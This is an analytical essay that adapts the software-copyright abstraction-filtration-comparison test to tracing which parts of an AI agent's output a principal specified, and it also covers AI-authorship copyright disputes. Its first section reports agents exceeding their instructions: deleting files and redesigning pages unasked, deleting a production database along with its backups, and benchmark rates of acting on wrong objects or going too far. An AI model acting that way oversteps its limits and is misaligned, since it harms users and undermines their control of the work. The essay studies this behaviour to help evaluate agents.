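# Separating what a principal specified from what an AI agent filled in

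## What an instruction settles and what it leaves open

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) roughly defines an AI agent as a system that pursues a goal by taking in its surroundings, reasoning step by step and acting, with little human intervention. It describes coding agents as the kind that work inside software projects and write, run and debug their own scripts. People direct agents in ordinary language, and a request is nearly always much shorter than the work it produces. Part of the finished work therefore comes from the request, and the rest comes from the AI model, the software around it, or the circumstances in which the agent worked. Anyone who has to judge or repair the work needs to separate these contributions. US courts face a similar problem in software copyright cases, where they have to separate the protected parts of a program from the unprotected ones. Their method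 may be adaptable to agents, although nobody seems to have applied the whole method to them.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A user who runs a web shop opens a coding agent and asks it to add a password-reset page to the shop, send the reset link through the existing mail service, and leave the checkout alone. Some minutes later the agent reports that it has finished. Comparing the shop before and after, the user finds this:

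1. A password-reset page exists.
2. The reset link goes out through the existing mail service.
3. The checkout is unchanged.
4. A new database table stores reset tokens, the one-time codes that make each link valid.
5. The new code uses the shop's existing framework, the set of ready-made parts underneath all its pages.
6. Reset links expire after 60 minutes.
7. The page has a cheerful tone.
8. The code depends on a new third-party library.
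9. The login page has a new design.
10. The old mail templates are gone, because the agent deleted them.

Each item is an element, meaning one separable feature of the output or one action of the agent. How finely to divide the result is a matter of judgment, and someone else could list five elements or fifty. By this count, the user made three requests and got ten elements.

### Who writes the instruction

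The user is a principal, a person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts, but seldom the only one. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* names three main principals for Anthropic's Claude models: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the models, and the users of those products. Third parties are people whose interests the model should weigh but who give it no orders. The shop's customers are third parties, even though their passwords are at stake. OpenAI divides authority in a similar way. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

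A developer puts standing text in the system prompt, which the model receives before anything the user types and which the user often never sees. The user types their request in the user prompt. Suppose the company behind the coding tool tells the agent in the system prompt to prefer well-known libraries to hand-written security code. If the new library (element 8) follows from that instruction, then the company asked for it, even though the person who runs the shop did not.

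The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, permissions and standing instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a harness and describes a loop in which the model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to an outside service, and the harness runs it and returns the result, until the turn is over. The scaffold's settings also determine whether a human has to approve each step. Products add more layers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists custom instructions, memory and monitoring among the parts of a product that lie outside the model. A preference the user typed months ago can reach the agent today through custom instructions or memory.

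Instructions can also arrive late. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) reports on more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 language models. Across six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the models received a task in pieces, with at most one new piece per turn, than when they received the same task in one complete message. The models filled in missing details early, often wrongly, and then relied on their own earlier attempts after the right information had arrived. The models were from early 2025, so the size of the drop may well be out of date. The mechanism still matters here, because by the time a user mentions the checkout in a third message, the agent may already have built something on a guess about it.

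"The instruction" is best understood as everything the principals have told the agent by the time it acts, whoever wrote it and wherever it appears.

### Where an element can come from

Specified content is what the principals put into the instruction and whatever logically follows from it. Using the existing mail service (element 2) is specified because the user named it.

Dictated content is whatever the task or environment forces once the instruction is given, so nobody chose it. If the shop's server can only run pages that use its current framework, the framework (element 5) is dictated, because the user never mentioned it and the agent had no alternative.

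Filled-in content is what the instruction left open and the agent supplied. Without the imagined line in the system prompt, the new library would be an example, since no principal asked for it and the agent could have written the same function without it.

Some of what an agent fills in is habit and some is chance, and a single run cannot show which. Suppose the same agent gets the same request twenty times, each time in a fresh copy of the shop. If the links expire after 60 minutes in nearly every run, the 60 minutes (element 6) are a default, something the model reliably does when nothing in its instructions addresses the point. If the page comes out cheerful in eight runs, sober in seven and curt in five, the tone (element 7) is neither specified nor a default. It is run variation, a choice that changes when the same request runs again. OpenAI uses "default" a little differently, for the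 "best guess" behavior it wants from a model when neither user nor developer has given a preference. Those defaults are written policy, while a default in the sense used here, such as the 60-minute expiry, may not appear in any policy.

The boundary of what a principal specified is less clear than the mail service example suggests. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) is about agents that consider a choice that meets a requirement and then choose one that does not, for a reason they find acceptable. In its formal definition, whether a choice meets a requirement depends on a set of premises, and the agent's premises can include conclusions that the task description never stated. This can go wrong with the instruction to leave the checkout alone (element 3). Suppose the agent edits a style file that the login page and the checkout share. It has followed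 the instruction if "the checkout" means the files in the checkout folder, as the agent might assume, but not if it means what customers see when they pay, as the user might assume.

### What the user said, meant and would approve

An earlier OpenAI *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. This fits the words of the request, but no ordinary user would mean it. Ji and colleagues cite a more damaging incident from 2026 at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The user meant the work to stay there, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit, and the agent deleted the live production database along with its backups.

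Inferring what someone meant is harder when there may be nothing definite to infer. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and sorted the gaps in what users convey into three kinds. The expiry time fits any of them, depending on the user:

- The user does not care, and any reasonable time will do. Ram and colleagues call this gap underconstrained.
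- The user has 15 minutes in mind, perhaps because of a company rule, and forgot to write it down. The gap is underexpressed.
- The user has never thought about it, but would accept one hour and reject a week on seeing them. The gap is indeterminate, and the user forms the missing preference only when faced with the options.

The code contains the same 60 minutes in all three cases. Only the user with the 15-minute rule can complain that the agent missed something they already meant. An agent working for the user who has never thought about it could search every message and file without finding an answer, because none exists until somebody raises the question.

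Askell and Carlsmith divide what a principal wants in another way. They ask Claude to attend to immediate desires, which it should read "neither too literally nor too liberally"; final goals, the deeper objectives behind a request; and background desiderata, the standards a user holds without thinking to mention them. One of their examples is that a user probably does not want the model to switch to a different coding language. By the same reasoning, the user of the web shop almost certainly meant the agent to keep the existing framework, and would have meant it even if the server could run anything. An element can therefore be both dictated and meant, so knowing where it came from does not settle whether the user wanted it.

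What a user would approve on reflection may also differ from what they instructed. Suppose the checkout contains a "forgot your password?" link that leads to a dead address. The user said to leave the checkout alone and meant it, but would probably want the link fixed if they knew about it. OpenAI's October 2026 revision addresses this kind of case. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reproduces the passage that limits this judgment. The model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think again, and may raise such points, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide "as a decision the user has already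 made". Reporting the dead link stays within that limit, but quietly repairing it would mean acting on a prediction against an express instruction.

Approval after the fact is weak evidence of what somebody meant beforehand. The user may be delighted with the redesigned login page (element 9), but this does not show that the request covered it. Ram and colleagues warn, drawing on earlier work, that people who repeatedly accept a system's suggestions can come to believe the ideas were their own. If so, the user's answer to "did you want this?" a week later partly reflects the agent's influence.

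### Two questions that one score cannot answer

The user of the web shop wants to know whether the agent did what they meant, and where anything they don't want came from. Evaluators usually give an agent's result one score, for completing the task or for general quality, and the user can't learn either of these things from it.

Intent fidelity is the degree to which a result matches what the principal meant, as distinct from how good it is in general. One agent might deliver a plain password reset page and change nothing else, while another delivers a handsome one, redesigns the login page equally well and deletes the old mail templates. A reviewer grading workmanship could reasonably give the first result a seven and the second a nine. But if the shop's order confirmations depended on those templates, the user would prefer the first, because the user cares about intent fidelity.

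Ji and colleagues call scoring by completion "the wrong instrument" for this reason, and their benchmark shows how much it can hide. They gave coding agents 69 kinds of software-operations task, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, each in 32 wordings that ranged from fully explicit to vague. The environment and the correct action were the same for every wording of a task. After each run, a program checked the state of the system against a list of objects the agent should have changed and a list of those it should have left alone. It recorded separately whether the agent did the right thing and nothing more, whether it acted on a wrong object, and whether it did more than the task required.

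| Model and scaffold | Right action and nothing more | Acted on a wrong object | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% |

Of the five pairings of model and scaffold in the study, DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode had the highest rate on every measure, making it both the most successful agent and the most dangerous. This was largely because it acted in 83% of runs, while the Haiku pairings acted in about half. Whether it is the better agent depends on how much worse it is to delete the wrong thing than to leave a job undone, and a single average hides that judgment. Depending on the pairing, agents overstepped in one way or the other in 27.0% to 46.3% of scored runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The agents ran without human confirmation, and the scoring recognized only one correct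 action per task, so some defensible alternatives may have counted as errors.

A quality score helps even less in tracing the source of an unwanted element. In the same study, the model Codex-5.1-mini asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and in 10.5% inside OpenCode. Much of that difference comes from the software around the model, but someone who saw only the OpenCode runs could easily conclude that the model itself rarely asks. Ji and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the Codex scaffold has a built-in tool for asking the user questions. They still think the tendency to ask depends mainly on the model, because Haiku 4.5 asked often in both of its scaffolds (38.3% and 44.5% of runs).

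The web shop's new library could also have come from several sources. The user may have mentioned it in an old custom instruction. The tool's developer may have recommended it in the system prompt, or the scaffold may have come with it already installed. The model may tend to use it, or may have picked it only this once. Each source requires a different fix, but the finished code looks the same in every case. There is usually no record to check, either. Ram and colleagues found that when a user and a system shape a request together, most systems discard the information about who contributed which part.

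## How courts separate the layers of a computer program

Courts that hear software copyright cases seldom have a record of who contributed what, either. Direct evidence of copying is rare, as Becker (1986) noted in *Whelan Associates, Inc. v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory, Inc*, an early decision on the structure of programs. Judges usually have to compare two finished programs and work out why they are alike. The defendant may have copied the plaintiff, or both programs may run on the same kind of computer or use methods every programmer knows. Copying breaks the law only if the defendant took something that copyright protects.

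### What copyright leaves free

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea and leaves the idea free for anyone to use. The US Copyright Act also excludes processes, systems and methods of operation. The Supreme Court made this distinction for practical works in Baker v. Selden (1879), which Walker (1992) recounts in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*. Selden had copyrighted a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included ruled forms for using it. Baker published very similar forms. The Court held that Selden's copyright covered neither the system nor the forms, because the forms were a necessary part of using the system. Patents can protect a method, but only if it is new and not obvious.

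Congress has classed computer programs as literary works. In *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023), the Federal Circuit compared a program to a novel. The code, which lawyers call the literal part, corresponds to the words on the page. The nonliteral part is the program's architecture and the organization of its parts, which correspond to the chapters, characters and plot.

A rival can take the nonliteral part of a program without copying any code, such as by rewriting the program in another language. If copyright covered only the code, the rival would get the most expensive part for free, since writing the code accounts for only 20% of the cost of developing a program, according to an estimate Becker cites. But if copyright covered everything above the code, the first company to write a payroll program might be able to stop anyone else from writing one.

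### Hand's series of abstractions

The method that courts now use for this problem began with *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (Hand, 1930). Learned Hand, a judge on the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had to decide whether the film *The Cohens and the Kellys* infringed the copyright in the stage comedy *Abie's Irish Rose*. *Silent Similarity* (Litman, 2015) explains that most of the well-known copyright cases of that period raised the problem of how a work made entirely of pictures could infringe one made entirely of words. A judge could not settle such a case by matching sentences.

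Hand observed that many descriptions fit the same play, each more general than the last because it leaves out more of what happens. The most general might be a bare statement of the subject, or only the title. For *Abie's Irish Rose*, the series might run like this:

1. The dialogue, word for word.
2. The scenes in order. A Jewish merchant's son introduces his secret Irish Catholic wife as Jewish, for example, and a year later both fathers arrive at Christmas with presents for a grandchild.
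3. Two fathers of different faiths oppose their children's marriage on religious grounds and make peace over the grandchildren.
4. A Jewish father and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, grandchildren arrive and the fathers are reconciled.
5. The children of two hostile families marry.

At some point in such a series, the description becomes too general to belong to the author, because owning it would let the author stop other people from using mere ideas. Hand found that the play and the film shared only the fourth description. In the film, religion plays no part, and the fathers make peace over an inheritance. The characters common to both works were stock figures. Hand therefore ruled for the film company.

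Hand offered no rule for where protection stops: "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." But Hand wrote that the line must still be drawn, though it will seem arbitrary wherever it falls, and that courts face such questions in nearly every case. Balganesh (2024), in *Learned Hand's Copyright Law*, calls Hand's judicial method "empowered incertitude" and credits it for much of these opinions' lasting influence. The phrase suits *Nichols*, where Hand admitted that the boundary was uncertain but had no doubt about which side of it the film was on.

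### Whelan and the single purpose

Becker's 1986 case was about software for running a dental laboratory, which makes dental prosthetics. Elaine Whelan, an experienced programmer, interviewed people at Jaslow Dental Laboratory and other laboratories, then wrote a program called Dentalab to handle orders, billing, stock and accounts. Rand Jaslow, an officer of the laboratory, later began a program called Dentcom that did much the same on smaller computers. Whelan's company sued over Dentcom, which was written in a different programming language and was not a direct translation of Dentalab.

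Whelan's expert testified that most of the file structures and the screen displays were virtually identical, and that five important routines, including order entry and invoicing, worked in almost the same way. Jaslow's expert pointed to differences in programming style, algorithms and data structures, but conceded "overall structural similarities". The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and some neighboring states, upheld the finding of infringement.

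In Whelan v. Jaslow, the court separated idea from expression by treating the purpose of a practical work as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. If there are several ways to achieve the purpose, the way the programmer chose is expression. The court identified the idea of the Dentalab program as the efficient management of a dental laboratory. Since a laboratory can be managed efficiently in many ways, Whelan's company could own nearly every choice more specific than that purpose.

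Other judges and many scholars thought this went too far. A program consists of smaller routines, and Walker points out that each is itself a program with its own idea. The idea of an invoicing routine is to produce invoices, and Whelan's company could no more claim that idea than the idea of running a laboratory. Ebel (1993), writing for a later court in *The Gates Rubber Company v. Bando Chemical Industries, Limited*, still thought the rule useful as long as the judge looks for more than one idea in a program.

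### What happened in Computer Associates v. Altai

Computer Associates sold CA-SCHEDULER, a program that controlled which jobs IBM mainframes ran and when. These mainframes used one of three operating systems, and a program written for one would not normally run on another. The company therefore put all the code that dealt with the operating system into a component called ADAPTER. The rest of the scheduler sent its requests to ADAPTER, which translated them for whichever operating system the computer used.

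Altai sold a rival scheduler called ZEKE and wanted a version for a second operating system. It hired Claude Arney, a Computer Associates programmer who had worked on ADAPTER. Arney brought copies of ADAPTER's source code, the text that programmers write, knowingly breaching agreements with Computer Associates. Arney then persuaded James Williams of Altai that ZEKE needed a similar component, without mentioning where the idea came from, and wrote it in about four months. Altai named it OSCAR. About 30% of the code in its first version, OSCAR 3.4, came from ADAPTER.

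Computer Associates sued in August 1988. The trial court accepted that nobody at Altai except Arney had known about the stolen code. Williams asked Arney which sections came from ADAPTER and organized a rewrite, without looking at ADAPTER's code himself. Altai locked Arney's copy away and kept him out of the project. Eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR 3.4 wrote new code from a description of the operating system services that ZEKE used. They took about six months and finished OSCAR 3.5 in November 1989.

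Altai accepted that OSCAR 3.4 infringed and did not contest the award of $364,444. The appeal concerned OSCAR 3.5. Computer Associates argued that it still had ADAPTER's structure, even though its code was different. The trial judge, George Pratt, had assumed for the sake of argument that Altai had access to ADAPTER's code during the rewrite. The copyright claim therefore depended on whether the two programs were similar in any way that copyright protects.

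### The three steps

Walker's opinion for the Second Circuit sets out what is now known as the abstraction-filtration-comparison test.

Abstraction applies Hand's series to a program. The court starts with the code and works up to the program's ultimate function, retracing the designer's steps in reverse. At the lowest level, the program is a set of individual instructions, grouped into modules that each do one job. At the next level, the court replaces each module's instructions with a statement of what the module does. Higher up, it replaces several modules with a statement of what they do together, until only the ultimate function is left. In a business ledger program, the bottom level might contain the instructions for changing one entry. A higher level would contain a module that updates the list of customers who owe money, and the top level would be the purpose of keeping a ledger.

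Filtration removes whatever copyright does not protect at each level. The court takes out the ideas themselves and then applies three filters.

The efficiency filter rests on a doctrine called merger. When there is essentially only one way to express an idea, the expression merges with the idea, and protecting the expression would give the author control of the idea. A programmer may in theory have countless ways to write a module, but only one or two that are efficient. The court must therefore decide whether a particular set of modules is necessary to carry out part of the program's process efficiently, and if it is, copyright does not protect the choice.

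Walker's second reason for this filter is about evidence. Programmers generally try to be efficient, so two working independently may well arrive at the same design. An efficient structure that appears in both programs is therefore about as likely to come from independent work as from copying, which makes it weak evidence that the second programmer copied the first.

The second filter removes features that external factors dictate. It comes from the doctrine of scènes à faire, the stock scenes that a subject calls for. In an earlier case about works on the Hindenburg airship disaster, the Second Circuit had refused to count scenes in German beer halls as evidence of infringement, because such scenes are standard in stories about Nazi Germany. For software, Walker lists five such factors:

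- the mechanical specifications of the computer
- compatibility with other programs
- the design standards of computer manufacturers
- the demands of the industry that will use the program
- programming practices that the computer industry widely accepts

One court had applied this reasoning to teleprompter software, finding that any such program would contain the same four modules.

The third filter removes material in the public domain, which anyone may use. Walker includes program elements that have become freely available through exchanges between programmers. These elements remain free to use even when someone puts them into a copyrighted program.

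The last step is comparison. Sometimes filtering leaves nothing to compare. When something does remain, which Walker calls "the golden nugget", the court asks whether the defendant copied any of it and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

### How OSCAR 3.5 fared

Pratt used five levels: object code (the zeros and ones the computer reads), source code, parameter lists, services required and general outline. A parameter list contains the information that modules pass to one another. Pratt considered parameter lists together with macros, which are single instructions that set off a series of operations. The appeals court accepted the following findings.

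| Part of the program | Similarity to ADAPTER | Why it did not count |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Virtually no identical lines | Nothing left to compare |
| Parameter lists and macros | A few resembled protected parts of ADAPTER | The few contributed little to the program, and the evidence about them was weak; the rest were in the public domain or functionally necessary |
| Services requested from the operating system | The lists overlapped | The operating system and the connected application determined them |
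| Organizational charts | Similar | Simple and obvious to anyone who knew what the programs did |

Computer Associates objected that copyright can protect obvious expression. Walker replied that Pratt had used "obvious" for features that follow from the task, not from the author's creativity, and that the scènes à faire doctrine already excludes such features from protection. The Second Circuit affirmed that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe.

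The appeals court did correct Pratt for filtering OSCAR 3.5, the program accused of copying, instead of the plaintiff's program, ADAPTER. Filtering is meant to define what the plaintiff owns, and the defendant's program may contain a lot of original material that has no bearing on this. Sorting that material wastes time and can mislead. Suppose a copied routine makes up 2% of the defendant's large program but is the main reason anyone buys the plaintiff's small one. A judge who starts from the defendant's program could easily dismiss the routine as a detail. In this case the mistake made no difference, because Pratt had found practically nothing protectable in OSCAR 3.5. According to Walker, Pratt had at worst been "overly thorough".

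An element filtered out of a copyright claim may still be protected under another law. Computer Associates also claimed that Altai had misused its trade secrets, which can include ideas and processes that copyright does not protect. The Second Circuit at first rejected this claim, then reconsidered and sent it back to the trial court.

### Six levels in Gates Rubber

Each federal appeals court sets the law for its own region unless the Supreme Court rules on the point. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, adopted the test a year later in an opinion by Judge Ebel, which added detail. Gates Rubber made industrial belts, and its program Design Flex let a salesperson enter facts about a machine and get the right belt for it. Steven Piderit left Gates for a competitor, Bando, and produced a similar program called Chauffeur. The trial court found that Bando had copied ten protected elements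 of Design Flex.

Ebel wrote that a court can often divide a program into at least six levels:

| Level | What it describes | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | What the program is for | Never protected |
| Structure or architecture | How the modules work together, and in what order | Depends on the program |
| Modules | The operations, and the kinds of data they act on | The basic function is almost never protected |
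| Algorithms and data structures | The exact steps of an operation, and the exact form of the data | Depends on the program; may be an unprotected process |
| Source code | The text in a programming language | Almost always protected, unless merger or scènes à faire applies |
| Object code | The zeros and ones the computer reads | As for source code |

The top and bottom levels of the table are fairly predictable, so most disputes are about the levels between them. Ebel declined to prescribe a strict method for dividing programs because these levels will not fit every program. He expected experts to help in most cases.

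Gates Rubber also shows how filtering can remove the most valuable part of a program. Design Flex combined published formulas with numerical constants that Gates had worked out through thousands of hours of testing. The trial judge thought the constants were central to the dispute and gave them special weight. On appeal, Gates argued that its engineers had to judge which figure best represented each set of results. But Ebel held that the constants were facts because they recorded physical relationships that already existed. Under a 1991 Supreme Court decision, Feist v. Rural Telephone, no amount of work makes a fact protectable. The Tenth Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Bando had taken a substantial part of whatever was left.

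Gates had no copyright in the constants, but they were still good evidence of where Chauffeur came from. A court that filters before comparing loses information about whether copying happened at all, so Ebel suggested that judges will often do well to compare the two whole programs before filtering anything. If the defendant's program contains the plaintiff's unprotected details, the defendant is more likely to have copied the protected ones too. This is consistent with Walker's advice to disregard efficient structures, because independent programmers often arrive at the same efficient design. They are much less likely to arrive at the same long series of test-based figures, particularly if an engineer's judgment went into each.

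### Who has to prove what

Filtering could be a lot of work, and in the SAS case both the trial court and the appeals court had to decide how to divide it between the two sides. SAS Institute sells software for analyzing data, and its users write their own programs in the SAS Language. World Programming built a competing system that could run the same programs. SAS's claim concerned the "Input Formats" (the vocabulary and syntax of the commands) and the "Output Designs" (how results appear). It did not allege that World Programming had copied any code.

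The trial court in Texas found no clear rule in its own region, so it borrowed one from another appeals court:

1. The plaintiff shows that it has a valid copyright and that the defendant did copy. Timely registration creates a presumption that the copyright is valid.
2. The defendant says why the copied material is unprotected, naming the specific ground, and supplies evidence where appropriate.
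3. The plaintiff then has to show precisely which parts are protected after all.

SAS met the first requirement. World Programming answered that a 1976 version of the SAS software was in the public domain, that many current formats were identical or nearly identical to those in that version, and that anyone was free to use the SAS Language. Its expert also listed open-source elements, mathematical and statistical elements, and conventional displays such as tables and graphs. SAS responded that its work was creative and had been copied, but neither SAS nor its expert separated the protected parts from the rest. The trial judge excluded the expert's report and dismissed the case.

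The Federal Circuit, a national appeals court that mainly hears patent cases, had to apply the Fifth Circuit's law. It affirmed by two votes to one. The majority held that a plaintiff cannot establish protection merely by calling an element creative or pointing out that other choices were available. This leaves little of the old Whelan rule, which treated a choice among alternatives as expression.

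In dissent, Judge Newman argued that the majority had put the burden on the wrong party. The court that devised the three-stage rule had warned against making plaintiffs prove a negative, and had said that a plaintiff's silence is not enough for the defendant to win. Newman also reported SAS's argument that World Programming had copied the improvements and new material SAS added in the 45 years after the 1976 version, not the 1976 version itself. According to SAS, World Programming's own expert admitted on cross-examination that all the Input Formats the expert examined had changed since 1976. Crouch (2023), in *Federal Circuit Narrows Scope for Copyrighting Software Function*, called the ruling controversial.

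The majority answered that the burden had returned to SAS only after World Programming produced persuasive evidence. This rule is reasonable for the elements the evidence covers. It is harder to defend for elements the evidence missed, because a defendant who shows that a substantial portion of the material is unprotected can then require the plaintiff to show that the rest is protected.

### Objections to the test

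Whoever applies the test must choose the levels, and the choice can decide the case. Pratt used five and Ebel six, but courts don't have to use either set. In Whelan, the division of the software into order entry, invoicing and accounts looks like expression if the only idea is running a laboratory efficiently. One level down, each of these jobs is a separate idea, and a court might well find that any program for such a business needs them. Butler (1992), in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright*, complained that the Altai opinion fails to establish a coherent doctrine.

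Walker conceded part of this, writing that the limits of protection for program structure were "not completely clear" and leaving later cases to define them. Ebel's reply is that the levels are only a tool for finding what to filter and do not determine what copyright protects. Examining several levels also makes any single choice less important, since an idea that the analyst misses at one level may be visible at another. But two careful analysts could still disagree about the middle levels, as Hand probably would have expected.

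Another objection is that filtering piece by piece can throw away an original combination, such as a novel, which belongs to its author even though none of its individual words do. Newman made this argument in SAS's favor, relying on Feist, where the Supreme Court said an original selection or arrangement can be protected even if every item in it is a plain fact. The majority accepted the principle but said SAS had offered no evidence about its selection or arrangement either, so it would have lost under any test. They added that not every arrangement qualifies, and that the telephone directory in Feist had not.

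That answers SAS's claim more convincingly than it answers the objection. The levels offer some protection, because the way modules fit together is an element at the structural level, and a court can examine it there after rejecting every module separately. An analyst who works only through a list of small parts will miss this arrangement, so it is safer to give it its own entry on the list.

The test also requires technical knowledge that most judges do not have. Hand thought expert witnesses lengthened trials and confused the court, and he wanted to exclude them from cases about plays. The Second Circuit generally had ordinary observers decide whether a defendant had taken too much, but Walker relaxed this rule for software because they cannot easily understand a program. Pratt had appointed Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as the court's own expert, with the consent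 of both companies. Computer Associates complained that Pratt relied too heavily on Davis's opinions, but the appeals court was satisfied that Pratt had made the final decision.

Even with expert help, courts can still have trouble separating a program's layers. In Gates Rubber, the trial court protected "menus", "sorting criteria", "control flow" and "data flow" without defining exactly what it meant by them. It also treated the engineering module and the design module as separate, but the Tenth Circuit could not tell from the record whether they were. Without knowing what the elements are, a court cannot reliably filter out the unprotectable ones.

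Courts elsewhere have ruled on whole categories. SAS also sued World Programming in Britain, where the High Court referred questions of European law to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the Federal Circuit's summary, the European court answered that copyright protects neither what a program does nor the format of its data files, although reproducing a protected program can still infringe. The British courts then ruled for World Programming. Such rules are easier to apply, but they don't protect even an unusually original format. World Programming was still held liable on other grounds in a separate case in North Carolina, where a jury found that it had fraudulently induced SAS to enter into a license agreement and had broken the state's law on unfair trade practices. The damages came to more than $79 million.

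## Telling human choices from machine choices in AI-assisted works

In the software cases, people had written both programs, so no court had to ask whether a human had made a particular choice. Generative AI raises that question because US copyright covers only what a human author created. Someone who makes a comic book or program with an AI model and wants to own the copyright has to separate their own choices from the model's. A "choice" here is any feature that could have been different, whether or not anyone thought about it.

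### What the Copyright Office will register

The US Copyright Office first considered in 1966 whether a machine could be an author. In 1973 it wrote into its rules that a work must originate with a human (Skaist, 2026, *Copyrightability and Scope of Protection for AI-Assisted Works*). Courts have applied the same principle to nature. In a 2011 case, an appeals court denied an artist copyright in a wildflower display because a garden owes most of its appearance to natural forces (Huang, Yew and Venkatasubramanian, 2025, *Copyrighting Generative AI Co-Creations*).

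In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. applied the principle to AI. Stephen Thaler had tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by his "Creativity Machine". The court held that the Copyright Act requires every work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". It did not decide whether the Constitution also requires this. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), considers the point settled.

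Thaler had presented the picture as the machine's own work, so the court had no human choices to separate from the machine's. But it noted that the Copyright Office registers works by people who use AI, and in most of those a person made some of the choices and a model made the others.

The second part of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, explains how the Office treats such works. Using AI to assist human expression does not reduce copyright protection, but the Office looks more closely when the system makes the expressive choices. It decides case by case, based on how a person used the system. It concluded that people who prompt generative AI in the ways now common do not have enough creative control over the output to be its authors. But if someone feeds in their own writing or drawing and it is still perceptible in the output,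 that person is the author of at least that portion.

Hand's series of abstractions helps explain the conclusion about prompts. "A cat asleep on a piano" fits countless pictures, and even if a person had painted one of them, anyone could use that idea without infringing the copyright. When someone uses the phrase as a prompt, the model supplies the particular cat and piano.

The Office had already divided one work in this way. In 2023 it reconsidered the registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel whose images Kristina Kashtanova had generated with Midjourney, a text-to-image service. The Office let her keep the copyright in the story and the arrangement but not in the images. It explained that Midjourney starts from random noise, so the user cannot predict what picture a prompt will produce. Kashtanova's copyright in the arrangement is the kind of protection for a combination that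 Judge Newman wanted for SAS.

Also in 2023, the Office refused to register a photograph that an artist named Sahni had taken and then run through RAGHAV, an AI painting app. Sahni also supplied van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as a model for the style and a number for how strongly to apply it. The Office reasoned that the app had determined which elements appeared, where they went and what colors they were.

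### Allen's 600 prompts

Jason Allen's dispute with the Copyright Office may show how far prompting can support a claim of authorship. Allen entered more than 600 prompts into Midjourney, chose one image from a set of four and cropped it. The Office refused to register the result, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which had won first place at the Colorado State Fair. It treated the number of prompts as evidence against Allen, saying that Midjourney does not follow prompts as direct instructions, so a user may need hundreds of attempts to get a satisfactory image.

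Allen sued in federal court in Colorado and in August 2025 asked for a ruling without a trial. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, Allen compared Midjourney to a camera and relied on Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (1884), in which the Supreme Court accepted a photographer as an author. Photographers qualify because they decide things like composition and lighting. The Office responded with its own motion in January 2026, arguing, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, that Allen wants credit for expression that Midjourney created. The case was still pending when Faegre Drinker wrote about it on May 28, 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

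The Office's inference from the number of prompts is weak. Photographers can also take hundreds of shots and keep one, as Huang and colleagues point out, and nobody doubts that they are authors. Allen's 600 prompts could have brought the image progressively closer to something he already had in mind, or he could have kept generating images until he liked one. Knowing which he did would be more informative than knowing the total.

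Other countries may decide such cases differently. In Li v. Liu (2023), the Beijing Internet Court upheld a user's copyright in an AI-generated image because it reflected the user's "intellectual investment" and personal expression. The court and the US Copyright Office both looked at what the human had contributed, but they disagreed about whether it was enough.

### Gervais and the cause of originality

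The legal scholar Daniel Gervais (2020), in *The Machine as Author*, proposed a general test before most of these disputes arose. A work must be original to have copyright, and Gervais argues that a human must have caused the originality. The test has four steps:

1. Find the choices that would make the work original if a person had made them.
2. Identify the ones a machine made and exclude them.
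3. If the machine made all or almost all of them, the work has no copyright.
4. If human choices remain, treat the machine's choices like material from the public domain, and protect only what the person added.

The last step relies on the familiar rule that an editor who publishes an old play with new notes owns the notes but not the play. Gervais adds that the test agrees with the law on joint authorship, which requires each coauthor to contribute something copyrightable. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Can Machines Be Authors* (2019) supports a similar result on grounds of accountability, arguing that nobody should have copyright in a machine's output unless the machine or a human standing in for it can take full responsibility, for instance when the output libels someone.

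The test is about causes, so a judge needs evidence of how a work was made and cannot apply the test just by reading the finished work. If one person wrote a poem and another generated the same poem with AI, only the writer would own a copyright.

The second step also depends on how generally one describes the work. If a person asks a model for a sonnet about a lighthouse, the person chose the form and subject and the model chose the words, so the question of who chose "the poem" has no single answer.

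### Skaist's use of the software test

Skaist, a patent lawyer, applies the abstraction-filtration-comparison test to AI-assisted works. At each level of abstraction, the court would also filter out whatever the AI contributed. Substantial similarity at any level that still contains human expression would be infringement.

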